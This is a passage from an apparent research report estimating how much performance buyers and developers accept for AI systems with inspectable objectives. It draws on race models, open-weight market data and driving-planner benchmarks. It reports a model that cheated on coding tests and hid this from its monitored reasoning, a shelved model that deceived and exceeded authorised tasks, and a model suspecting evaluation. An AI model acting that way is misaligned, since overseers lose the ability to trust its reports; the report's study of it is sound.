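The break-even penalty depends heavily on what the work is worth. If moving a trailer were worth €50, the same €6,000 would cover only 120 trailers, or 1.2%. Savings on accidents and paperwork therefore offset a larger penalty when the work is worth little compared with the harm it can do. A larger market also helps, because it spreads development costs over more trucks. If the inspectable software cost an extra €20 million to develop, on top of the costs in the table, that would come to €400 per truck per year for 10,000 trucks over five years. For 500 trucks it would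 come to €8,000 per truck per year, which is more than the whole saving.

A capability lag can go into the same condition if we know how quickly the leading system's value to buyers rises as models improve. Suppose it rises by 3% a month (another invented figure). At $g = 50$, a system with the lag for $k = 2$ is worth about 6% less to buyers than the leading system, and one with the lag for $k = 10$ about 19% less.

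A performance penalty may do less damage in real markets than in the port example, because buyers differ and a slightly worse product can keep some of them. Tsoy's model of competition allows for this. Suppose two firms sell close substitutes (0.9 on a scale where 1 means identical), and each has costs equal to half the highest price any buyer would pay. If one firm's costs rise by 10%, the model predicts that its sales fall by 18% and its profit by a third, but it stays in business. In the model, firms choose quantities and prices follow. Price competition could be much harsher where buyers can switch between near-identical services overnight, which is closer to the market Leike had in mind.

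### If the law bars the rival

Now suppose the law forbids end-to-end trucks in the yard and the inspectable truck qualifies for approval. The port no longer compares it with the best truck that engineers can build, only with the best option it may legally use. If $S_0$ is what that option leaves over, the condition becomes

$$v_I - c_I - a_I - r_I \;\ge\; S_0$$

At the port, the alternative is a human driver, who leaves €15,000 a year after costs. The inspectable truck costs €40,000 a year, so its work has to be worth at least €55,000, or 5,500 trailers, to match the driver. This raises its break-even penalty from 6% to 45%. If no human could do the job, the alternative would be to leave it undone, $S_0$ would be zero, and the break-even penalty would be 60%.

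A ban does less for the inspectable truck where people do the work cheaply. If the driver cost €50,000 in total instead of €80,000, the break-even penalty would be only 15%. The ban also has a price. With the truck in the table the port loses €4,000 a year compared with the end-to-end truck, and with one near the 45% limit it would lose about €39,000. And if the end-to-end truck can qualify through more testing and paperwork, the law has not barred it. It has only raised $r_E$, and the original condition still applies. (Standards can also be strict enough to drive suppliers out altogether, as Tsoy notes, and then nobody has a product to buy.)

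### When developers race

The break-even condition leaves out harm that nobody has to pay for, and Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks. Race models include such risks: developers compete for a prize, and a disaster hurts all of them.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, have each developer buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. If $X_p$ goes to performance and $X_s$ to safety, then

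$$p = B X_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha}\, p^{-\theta}$$

where $p$ is performance, $s$ is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, and the other letters are constants. A developer's chance of winning is its share of everybody's performance. The constant $\theta$ sets the safety tax. When it is positive, a more capable system needs more spending to stay equally safe.

A developer with a long lead can bear this penalty because small differences in performance hardly affect its chance of winning. With ten times its rival's performance, it wins 91% of the time, and giving up a tenth of its performance lowers that to 90%. For one of two equal developers, the same sacrifice lowers the chance from 50% to 47%. The difference between these losses grows if small leads count for more. If the chance of winning depended on the tenth power of performance, the equal developer's chance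 would fall from 50% to 26%, while the leader's would barely change. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that races in which small leads count for more are usually more dangerous.

Cheaper compute can make such a race less safe. Doubling both kinds of spending multiplies the odds of avoiding disaster by $2^{\alpha - \theta\beta}$. With $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$, the odds fall by 29% if $\theta$ is 2 and rise by 19% if $\theta$ is 0.5. Jensen and colleagues find that, when developers are identical, more expensive compute makes disaster less likely exactly when $\theta$ exceeds $\alpha/\beta$.

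Subsidising one developer works if the subsidy is very large, because the others can then hardly compete and the favoured developer can spend heavily on safety. A smaller subsidy can backfire if the safety tax is substantial. In tests where one developer was twice as productive as the other and the subsidy halved the price of compute, giving no subsidy was best when $\theta$ was high. Subsidising the more careful developer helps if it thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does, and if only the winner can cause a disaster. If their views are closer, the subsidy often makes a disaster more likely, because the rival neglects safety to keep up.

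Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model numerically for many sets of values, rather than by proving them. The result for very large subsidies also depends on the prize being fixed in size, because if better performance is valuable even without a rival, the leader has a reason to keep spending on it. The model has no term for inspectability, and it lets developers buy any amount of safety. It applies to inspectable objectives only to the extent that choosing one resembles giving up performance for safety.

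Trager, Bova and others have modeled what happens when research makes safety cheaper, and Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* presents an interactive version of their model. Developers may respond to cheaper safety by building riskier systems that perform better, which is called risk compensation, and competition can cancel the whole safety benefit. Risk compensation stops once developers reach a level where more performance is too expensive, and further safety improvements then always reduce risk. Careless developers are probably at that level already, so small improvements help most with them. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds risk compensation in races between states too, and finds that a state slightly behind a bitter rival is willing to cut corners on safety. By the same reasoning, a smaller performance penalty would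 help inspectable planners survive, but their owners might use the gain to drive faster and leave less room.

The models disagree about whether a shared danger restrains anyone. In Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a developer compares deploying first with letting its rival do so. Let $V$ be the value of the prize, $\pi$ the chance that the system is safe, $D$ the cost of a catastrophe to each side, $I$ the cost of deployment and $S$ the loser's share of the prize. The two options are equally good when

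$$(1-S)\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I \;=\; S\pi V - (1-\pi)D$$

The catastrophe term is the same on both sides and cancels, so its size makes no difference. This assumes that if one developer holds back, the other deploys anyway with the same chance of disaster. The developer deploys once $V$ exceeds $I/\big((1-2S)\pi\big)$. With $I = 10$ and $\pi = 0.5$, that threshold is 20 if the loser gets nothing and 100 if the loser gets 40% of the prize. Sharing the prize therefore slows the race, and so does liability that falls only on whoever deploys.

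*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each slow down in response to the other. Risk appears when the leading system gets ahead of what safety research can handle, and safety research advances at its own steady rate. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader can do better by pausing. In between, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. In one example, a leader whose rival never slows chooses to race at once, because holding back for a while would earn it 1.5% less. From a level start, both firms would have earned more by holding back together. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide what their unreleased systems can do, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival responds.

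*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how common rules for AI labs would change development time and the risk of catastrophe. It models three labs as they progress from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability research, safety research and customers all draw on the same chips. In the model, racing labs make this transition in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the share of compute used for capability research would lengthen the transition to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 4.1%. If every lab instead had to spend a quarter of its compute on safety but could still race, the chance would fall only to 53.6%.

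The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs would choose to race at that speed. The results are therefore illustrations rather than forecasts. Cutting capability research from 50% to 25% of compute delays arrival by only about four months, because the supply of chips keeps growing. But a lab that slows down alone risks losing the prize, because its rivals slow down less than it does. Under the common rule, all three labs arrive together, so each can bear a 51-month delay without falling behind the others.

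## How large a shortfall do AI buyers and developers accept today?

No company sells a frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available) with an inspectable objective, so nobody can observe how many customers would accept a weaker model that had one. The closest evidence comes from models that sell despite trailing the leaders, and from developers who gave up some performance or time for safety.

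### How far open-weight models trail

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model because its developer publishes the weights. Closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, run only on computers that the developer or its partners control. Despite the name, open-weight models are end-to-end trained networks, like closed models. They are a useful substitute here for designs with inspectable objectives only because they are usually worse than the best closed model and people use them anyway.

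In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the gap at three months and about 7 points.

The newest figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a public closed model first reached its score. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag had been 64 days when its weights were released on November 4. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so it is smallest when measured at release.

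The lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4–6 months on public ones but 8–10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. The private figure may be the better guide for a buyer whose task doesn't resemble any benchmark. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the best open model further behind on cybersecurity than Epoch AI's general average. All these comparisons leave out the stronger models that companies have not released.

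The formula for capability lag can convert these months into compute. If effective compute grows 10× to 50× a year, a design that trails by four months needs about 2.2 to 3.7 times as much training compute to match its rival.

### Tokens and money

OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can reach models from many companies through one connection. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found that closed models handled about 80% of its tokens (pieces of text, each roughly a word long), although they cost six times as much as open models on average. Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* dates the data to May–September 2025 and gives average prices per million tokens of $1.86 for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, which is closer to eight times as much.

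By mid-2026 the shares had reversed. The investor Tunguz calculated that open-weight models handled 69.1% of the tokens on the same marketplace. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that the open-weight share rose from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in the last full week of November 2026.

Closed models still take nearly three-quarters of the money spent on OpenRouter, which suggests that buyers have not stopped caring about a lag of a few months. Closed models' share of spending is larger than their share of tokens because they charge more per token. In 2025, they handled about 80 of every 100 tokens at six times the price of open models, so they earned 96% of the money (480 out of 500). The shares for late November 2026 imply that an average closed token now costs roughly ten times as much as an open one.

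Token counts measure how much text a model processes, regardless of its value. AI agents do long tasks by calling a model repeatedly, and they resend their earlier instructions, files and results with each call. In October 2026 the average agent request on OpenRouter carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person. Agents accounted for 79% of tokens in November but 21% of requests. One company that moves a busy agent to a cheap model can therefore change models' shares of tokens more than thousands of people switching chatbots can.

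Closed models' use grew even as their share fell. OpenRouter handled 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026. Based on the shares above, closed models' weekly volume rose fifteenfold, from about 3.7 trillion tokens to 55 trillion. Open-weight models accounted for most of the overall growth.

Spending is closer to what buyers think the work is worth, but it understates the usefulness of anything cheap. Some spending figures are also estimates. For example, the web-hosting company Vercel runs a similar service, and its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) values every request at list price, ignoring discounts.

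OpenRouter carried just under 1% of the market for running language models in 2025, and its customers want to be able to switch models. Its figures leave out chatbot subscriptions and the open models that companies run on their own machines. Larger firms may behave differently. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that the open-weight share of business traffic at the software company Databricks rose from 7.3% in July 2026 to 30.9% in November. The share rose quickly but was still much lower than OpenRouter's, and the comparison includes only models that Databricks hosts itself. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) gives figures for Vercel in August, and heise online (2026) reported in October that the open-weight share of Vercel's tokens had passed 70%.

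| Marketplace and period | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, May–September 2025 (Nagle and Yue) | about 20% | about 4% |
| Vercel, July 2026 (Vercel) | 36% | 8.6% |
| Vercel, August 2026 (Vaughan-Nichols) | 56% | 14% |
| Databricks, November 2026 (Blake) | 30.9% | no figure |
| OpenRouter, late November 2026 (OpenRouter) | 78% | just over 25% |

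Spending is concentrated in difficult work. In July 2026 Anthropic, which had no low-priced model, received 65% of spending on Vercel's service with 30% of the tokens. Its share of spending on coding agents was more than 80%. Customers on the service can change models by editing one line of code, so they presumably did not stay with Anthropic because switching was hard.

Open models that perform nearly as well as the closed leaders cost more than other open models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found in September that the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on a standard index, at 60% of the price, a far smaller discount than average. Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, the first open-weight models to get a noticeable share of Vercel's spending, cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models.

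### Estimates of demand

A low price might simply compensate buyers for a worse model. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, tested this with prices and usage from OpenRouter, which they matched to benchmark scores. For 152 models, they fitted an equation of the form

$$\ln(\text{price}) = a + b \times \text{score} + c \times \text{open} + \text{other features}$$

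where "open" is 1 for an open-weight model and 0 for a closed one. They estimated $c$ at about −2. Since $e^{-2}$ is about 0.13, an open-weight model costs about 87% less than a closed model *with the same score*. Most of the discount therefore has nothing to do with the lag. A likelier cause is that any firm with enough chips can run the same free weights, and these firms undercut each other. A company that built an inspectable model and kept it to itself would face no such pressure, and its customers would get no such discount.

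The same paper estimates how buyers respond to price. Demirer and colleagues compared firms that run the same open-weight model on the same day, and measured how each firm's token sales changed with its price. Comparing different models would mislead, because better models both cost more and attract more use. They found an elasticity of −1.11, so a firm that charges 10% more sells about 10% fewer tokens.

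A 10% higher price loses a seller about a tenth of its sales, even when other sellers offer the same model. This is surprisingly mild, given that Leike feared a 10% tax might be prohibitive. But OpenRouter's software chooses the seller for many customers, partly on price, so the figure doesn't purely reflect what customers want. It also covers only short-run changes. Most importantly, it doesn't measure how many people would leave a closed model for a different one, or how they would react to worse performance at the same price.

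Their data on quality are more useful for that last question. In December 2025 the best available model scored above 0.7 on the index they used, but half of all tokens went to models scoring 0.44 or less, and 90% went to models scoring about 0.6 or less. The average score was 0.51 for programming and 0.32 for translation. A score of 0.44 doesn't mean a model is 60% as useful as the best one, because ratios between index scores don't measure relative usefulness. Still, most text evidently goes through models that users know are well short of the best.

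Nagle and Yue found many customers who used a closed model when an open one was both cheaper and better on benchmarks. Moving them to the better model would have cut average prices by more than 70%. Extrapolated to the whole market, that would have saved $24.8 billion in 2025. They could not separate the possible reasons for these customers' choices. In Eastwood's account, Nagle mentions the cost of rebuilding systems around a new model, worries about reliability, regulation and security, and a mistaken belief that using an open model exposes private data.

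Customers will pay for things that benchmarks do not measure, and being able to check what a system aims at could become one of them. But loyalty and switching costs protect the products customers already use, and a new kind of model would start without either advantage. Practical problems may also deter more customers than a modest performance gap. Mozilla surveyed 1,411 developers about the obstacles to using open models, and 17% named insufficient performance, while 27% named the cost of infrastructure and 26% named security, privacy or compliance.

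### Penalties that developers chose

In 2026 several developers accepted a performance penalty that no law required. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026). Customers still got a large improvement, since the model's predecessor had scored 33%. The model also remained first among open-weight models in Raschka's December comparison.

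Moonshot had a particular reason to do this in training, because a developer that has published a model's weights cannot filter people's requests or take the model back. Moonshot also sacrificed performance on only one skill, which security teams want but most customers never use. A readable objective might lower performance on all tasks, and Moonshot's choice is weak evidence of whether a company would accept that.

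OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and then shelved it. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI later wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November, so customers waited between two and seven weeks longer for a new flagship. They had other new models to use in the meantime, such as GPT-6.1 Sol, which is on Databricks' list from early November.

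How much OpenAI sacrificed by holding the model back is unclear, because it might have done so for commercial reasons alone. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a worse product as well as a more dangerous one. Customers would notice those faults, but they might never notice that a well-behaved model had no readable objective.

Anthropic is the clearest example of a developer accepting a delay. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. (Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training.) He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse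 filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

At the growth rates used above, a delay that put Anthropic's models a full six weeks behind would be equivalent to using a design that needs 1.3 to 1.6 times as much training compute. The real effect could be much smaller. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, 2026) modelled the training delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. That is an estimate of the safety benefit rather than of Anthropic's lost sales, but it suggests that a six-week delay may set progress back by less than six weeks.

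Anthropic was also well placed to wait. Three days after the announcement, its Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in Raschka's comparison, and six weeks is less than half the lag of the best open-weight model. Jensen and colleagues' race model would predict this choice, since a developer with a lead loses little by giving some of it up, but a company in third place might choose differently.

### The price of readable reasoning

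Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People or other models can check it for signs of misbehaviour. It is not an inspectable objective, because the network generates it like any other output, it may omit what actually decided the answer, and editing it doesn't change the model's goals. But it still allows some inspection, and keeping it readable can reduce performance.

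OpenAI's researchers call this shortfall a "monitorability tax". In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) studied a model that cheated on programming tasks, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught far more of the cheating than one that saw only its actions. They then penalised the model during training whenever its reasoning revealed the cheating. A little of this made the model more capable and better behaved, but with too much, the model kept cheating and stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

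Because it is hard to tell when that change has happened, they suggest that developers may have to avoid strong training pressure on the reasoning. The tax is the improvement that such training would have brought.

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), also from OpenAI, found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. Developers could therefore make a second kind of sacrifice for monitorability by replacing a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model can perform equally well and is easier to monitor, but it uses more computation in total. If it costs a third as much per token and writes five times as many tokens (both figures invented), each answer costs 5/3 as much, a 67% tax in Leike's terms. The user probably also waits longer.

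So far developers have had readable reasoning without giving up much performance. Guan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good results, did not materially reduce monitorability at the scale used at the time. Models reasoned in words because that worked well. If a model performed much better when it reasoned in strings of numbers that no one could read, its developer would have to give up that advantage to keep the reasoning readable. There is no comparable case yet of a company doing so.

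The benefit of readable reasoning may be shrinking too. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently when it doesn't, so its reasoning during the test is a weaker guide to what it will do for customers. The less informative readable reasoning is, the smaller the performance penalty buyers and developers have reason to accept for it.

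### How much a market would bear without a law

Buyers seem to tolerate a large shortfall for routine work, since they already send most of their text to models well below the best, though mainly where those models are cheap. An inspectable model that needed two to four times as much training compute would trail the best models by about as much as open-weight models do, but it would have more development cost to recover and would lack the many competing hosts that push open-weight prices down. The break-even condition would therefore not include the savings that make open-weight models worth buying.

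For the hardest work, customers pay several times as much for the leading models, even when they could switch quickly. An inspectable model that was four months behind and cost the same would probably lose most of that business, unless buyers valued inspection highly. A company might be able to bear a lag of a few weeks, particularly if it started with the leading model.

Even that estimate may overstate the penalty developers would accept for a readable objective, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's delays were temporary and Moonshot's loss was limited to one skill. A developer that committed to a readable objective would have to bear the penalty in every new model, and the penalty would probably grow if the objective were written by hand.

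## How large is the penalty in driving when it is measured?

Researchers have run learned driving planners and planners with readable objectives through the same simulated traffic, so the performance penalty can be measured directly rather than inferred from what customers buy. The penalty on a test is the learned planner's score minus the readable planner's, so a positive number means the readable planner did worse.

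### How PDM-Closed chooses a path

PDM-Closed scores 15 candidate paths with a written formula and drives the best one. It sets the speed along each candidate with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which is more than twenty years old:

$$\text{acceleration} = a - a\left(\frac{\text{speed}}{\text{target speed}}\right)^{\delta} - a\left(\frac{\text{wanted gap}}{\text{actual gap}}\right)^2$$

Here $a$ and $\delta$ are constants, and the gap is the distance to the vehicle ahead. On an empty road, the car accelerates until it reaches its target speed. As the gap shrinks, the last term grows and the car brakes. Dauner and colleagues found that no single target speed suited every scene, because some made the car drive aggressively and others made it drive too slowly. They therefore run five target speeds and use the written score to choose among them.

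In the researchers' tests with reacting traffic, IDM alone scored 77 out of 100 and PDM-Closed scored 92. PDM-Closed scored 89 without the sideways variants, 88 without the range of speeds, and 86 without any forecast of other road users.

### A test that resembles the planner

Those scores come from nuPlan, a benchmark built from 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024, *Towards learning-based planning*). In each test, the planner takes over at a recorded moment and drives for 15 seconds. In non-reactive traffic, the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the planner does. In reactive traffic, IDM controls the other vehicles, but pedestrians and cyclists still follow the recording.

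nuPlan's closed-loop score multiplies a weighted average by penalties for causing a collision, leaving the drivable area, driving against the traffic and failing to make progress. The average weights time to collision at 5, progress at 5, the speed limit at 4 and comfort at 2. A car that gets 0.8 for progress and is otherwise faultless scores (5 + 4 + 4 + 2)/16, or 94%.

*RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for PDM-Closed with the same eight items as nuPlan's. The only difference in layout is that driving against the traffic lowers the average instead of multiplying it. The planner also uses a copy of nuPlan's controller and vehicle model, so it can predict how the simulator will move the car. These similarities give it some advantage in nuPlan that it would not have on a real road, where there is no set scoring formula.

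This advantage may be worth two or three points. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) tested planners that use their own cost functions, and the best scored 2.8 points below PDM-Closed in non-reactive traffic. The planners differ in other ways too, so this is only a rough guide. Developers can also train learned planners to fit the scoring rules. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) changed its network's training reward to follow nuPlan's scoring weights and gained about 2.5 points, but also doubled the amount of training.

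### Results in ordinary traffic

The standard test set, Val14, has 1,118 scenes of 14 types. Most of these figures are from Jaeger and colleagues, and the last row is from Look's collection of published results.

| Planner | What chooses the path | Non-reactive | Reactive | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Written score | 92.8 | 92.1 | 104 ms |
| Diffusion Planner | Network that imitates human drivers | 89.6 | 82.7 | 138 ms |
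| CaRL | Network trained by reward | 91.3 | 90.6 | 14 ms |
| CaRL, tuned to nuPlan | Network trained by reward | 93.9 | 93.1 | – |
| GIGAFLOW | Network trained against copies of itself | – | 93.8 | – |
| Diffusion Planner with refinement | Network plus written rules | 94.3 | 92.9 | – |

PDM-Closed easily beats the pure imitator, especially in reactive traffic, which behaves differently from the recordings the imitator learned from. It also beats standard CaRL by about 1.5 points, but CaRL needs about a seventh of the computing time. Tuned CaRL was the first purely learned planner to beat PDM-Closed in both reactive and non-reactive traffic. All the leading planners are close to the ceiling. The recorded human drivers score 93.5 in non-reactive traffic, or 96.2 if a better controller steers the car along their paths.

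The change over time is larger than any of these gaps. In 2023 the best learned planner that Dauner and colleagues tested scored 72 in reactive traffic, for a penalty of −20. By 2025 the penalty was between +1 and +2. Learned planners had improved with better methods and more training, while PDM-Closed had not become worse, as one would expect if only one of the two designs learns from data.

The last row of the table complicates the comparison because it covers a kind of refinement in which a network proposes paths and a written formula scores them. If the formula makes the final choice, the system has an inspectable objective, and the penalty in non-reactive traffic falls to roughly zero.

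GIGAFLOW takes the weights of its reward as inputs, so its operator can change a number in the finished system and get different driving. That meets the practical test for an inspectable objective, but the network does not calculate a score from those weights when it drives. It has only learned to behave differently when they change. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes networks trained in a similar way on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Their driving style varied with the settings as intended, but they disregarded stop signs, relied too much on other cars to cooperate, and exploited the reward at traffic lights. An operator could not have learned of these faults by reading the settings, so GIGAFLOW belongs with the end-to-end systems.

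*SPACeR* (2025) raises another worry, that planners which learn only from copies of themselves may drive in ways people find hard to predict. A high nuPlan score does not rule this out.

### A reward that people can read and a planner that they cannot

CaRL's training reward is short enough to audit by hand. At each time step $t$ it is

$$r_t = RC_t \times \prod_i p_{i,t} - T$$

where $RC_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car completed in that step. The factors $p$ lie between 0 and 1 and reduce this amount for lesser faults. Driving 4 km/h over the limit halves it, for example, and so does coming too close to a collision. If the car completes 0.4% of the route in a step while doing both, it earns 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1. A collision or a red-light violation ends the episode and subtracts $T = 1$.

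The reward looks poor by the check that Knox and colleagues applied to other rewards, which compares a car that crashes with one that stays parked. A car that drives perfectly for half the route and then crashes earns 50 − 1 = 49, while a parked car earns nothing. The reward still worked in training, because a car that arrives safely earns 100.

Older rewards added up separate marks for speed, position and direction. Jaeger and colleagues reproduced Roach, a well-known planner trained with this type of reward, in CARLA, another driving simulator. The reward gave the car marks at every step for matching a desired speed, which is zero at a red light, so a car standing still at a red light got full marks for speed with no risk of a crash. At a hypothetical light that is red for 50 seconds and green for 10, a car that never moves gets full marks for speed 83% of the time. Roach sometimes learned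 to sit through green lights and wait for the next red. This habit eventually disappeared in most training runs, but one finished planner still slowed from 4 to 3 metres per second as it approached a green light.

With CaRL's reward, a waiting car earns nothing and the whole route is worth only 100 points. Training with this simpler reward also used computing power better. With larger training batches, the CARLA score of the planner trained on Roach's reward fell from 34 to 2, while CaRL's rose from 21 to 38. A later version of CaRL reached 64 after 300 million training samples.

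CaRL is still not an inspectable-objective design, because its reward is used only in training, and a network with two million weights drives the car.

A rule-based planner, PDM-Lite, still leads in CARLA with 73 points, a penalty of −9. This result overstates PDM-Lite's ability, because the planner knows in advance which type of dangerous situation is coming and has special rules for some of them. It also drives more slowly, averaging 12.5 km/h against CaRL's 16.4 km/h.

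### When the other drivers behave more like people

nuPlan's reactive traffic is crude. Its vehicles keep to the centre of their lane and respond only to what is ahead of them. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, replaced the vehicles that matter most to the planner with a network that imitates human drivers, and let the rest follow their recordings. The new vehicles change lanes, cut in, edge around obstacles and give way at junctions. The researchers then tested the planners on a random set of scenes and on a hard set called Test14-hard.

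| Planner | Random set, IDM traffic | Random set, learned traffic | Hard set, IDM traffic | Hard set, learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 91.6 | 90.6 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| Diffusion Planner | 83.2 | 88.5 | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| Recorded human driver | 75.9 | 94.3 | 68.8 | 85.9 |

PDM-Closed stays ahead on the random set, though its lead shrinks from 8.4 points to 2.2. On the hard set, it goes from leading by 6.4 points to trailing by 8.4.

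Peng and colleagues think that rule-based planners had been benefiting from the simple traffic, and the planners' designs suggest how. Diffusion Planner learned from people, who leave room for each other, but IDM vehicles at a junction often keep going where a person would yield. PDM-Closed does not rely on others yielding, because it predicts that every other vehicle will hold its speed and direction. That prediction is reasonable for a vehicle that follows the centre of its lane, but not for one whose driver is about to cut in. The recorded human driver gains even more than Diffusion Planner does, which fits this explanation. So do the published results that Look collects for the hard set with recorded traffic, where Diffusion Planner scores 76.0 and PDM-Closed 65.1. On the hard scenes, PDM-Closed led only when IDM drove the other cars.

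But the deficit of 8.4 points probably overstates the penalty for a readable objective. According to Ghosh and colleagues, the hard set was filtered for cases in which PDM-Closed fails, so PDM-Closed would do badly on it against almost any planner. Look's best planner for nuPlan, which also uses a written cost function, scored 75.3 on the hard set with recorded traffic, almost level with Diffusion Planner. The learned traffic may also favour planners trained by imitation, because many of the vehicles repeat what they did around the original human driver. Peng and colleagues did not test CaRL, which learned by trial and error instead of imitation, so how it would rank is unknown.

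### Better candidates for a written score

Ghosh and colleagues show how much of PDM-Closed's problems come from the candidate trajectories it considers. PDM-Closed fixes its route at the start and cannot change lanes. Their planner, RAD, repeats the route search at every step, considers neighbouring lanes (including those for oncoming traffic), and adds typical manoeuvres taken from recordings of human driving. It also changes the objective slightly by adding a term for the distance to the destination and reducing the penalties for breaking lane rules when the road is blocked.

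On the hard set with IDM traffic, RAD scored 80.5, compared with 75.2 for PDM-Closed and 70.8 for the best learned planner in the comparison. The gaps were much larger on InterPlan, the set of rare situations in which PDM-Closed had scored only 42. RAD scored 72 there, and the best learned planner scored 40. Combining RAD with that learned planner raised the score only to 74.

The scores leave out the engineering work behind these results. RAD's designers knew where PDM-Closed failed and wrote a remedy for each failure. Such work is the development tax that Leike described, and engineers have to repeat it whenever a new kind of failure turns up. The comparison also leaves out CaRL.

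### Learning the rules from data

An objective can be readable even if nobody wrote it by hand. In *FLoRA* (Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan, 2025), people supply a vocabulary of 63 conditions and 20 actions, such as "the time to collision is safe" and "the ride is comfortable". A program called a Scoring Logic Network then learns from recordings of human driving how to combine them into rules and where to set the thresholds. Under one of these rules, a car may exceed the speed limit only if it overtakes at some point. Another requires the ride to be comfortable as long as the time to collision is safe, which leaves the car free to brake hard in an emergency.

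The recordings contain only good driving, so a rule that accepts everything fits them perfectly. The network learned only such rules when the researchers switched off either of two safeguards. One safeguard steadily tightens the thresholds, and the other favours rules that join conditions with "and" rather than "or".

They then gave PDM-Closed's 15 candidates to three different scorers. Because the candidates were the same each time, this is the cleanest measurement of how much making the objective itself readable reduces performance.

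| Scorer | Val14, non-reactive | Val14, reactive |
|---|---|---|
| Learned rules | 94 | 93 |
| Expert rules from PDM-Closed | 93 | 92 |
| Neural critic | 81 | 83 |

The learned rules beat the neural critic by 13 and 10 points, so readability brought no penalty here. The experiment included only one neural critic, though, and a better one might have scored higher. All the planners also received the true movements of other cars for the next four seconds, which would not be available in real driving. The rules are slightly harder to inspect than PDM-Closed's score. Each is clear enough alone, but there are 124 of them, and they can use only the vocabulary that people supplied.

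### Driving from camera images

All the nuPlan and CARLA planners above receive nearly perfect information about their surroundings, so those tests barely measure the loss between perception and planning.

Look tested this directly in November 2026 with HUGSIM, a simulator that produces realistic camera images from recordings of real drives and adds other cars to them. UniAD, a well-known end-to-end model, has a perception network and a learned planner. Look kept the perception network and replaced the learned planner with each of 16 textbook planners. The textbook planners use UniAD's detected objects, its forecasts and its estimate of where the road is, but have no detailed map.

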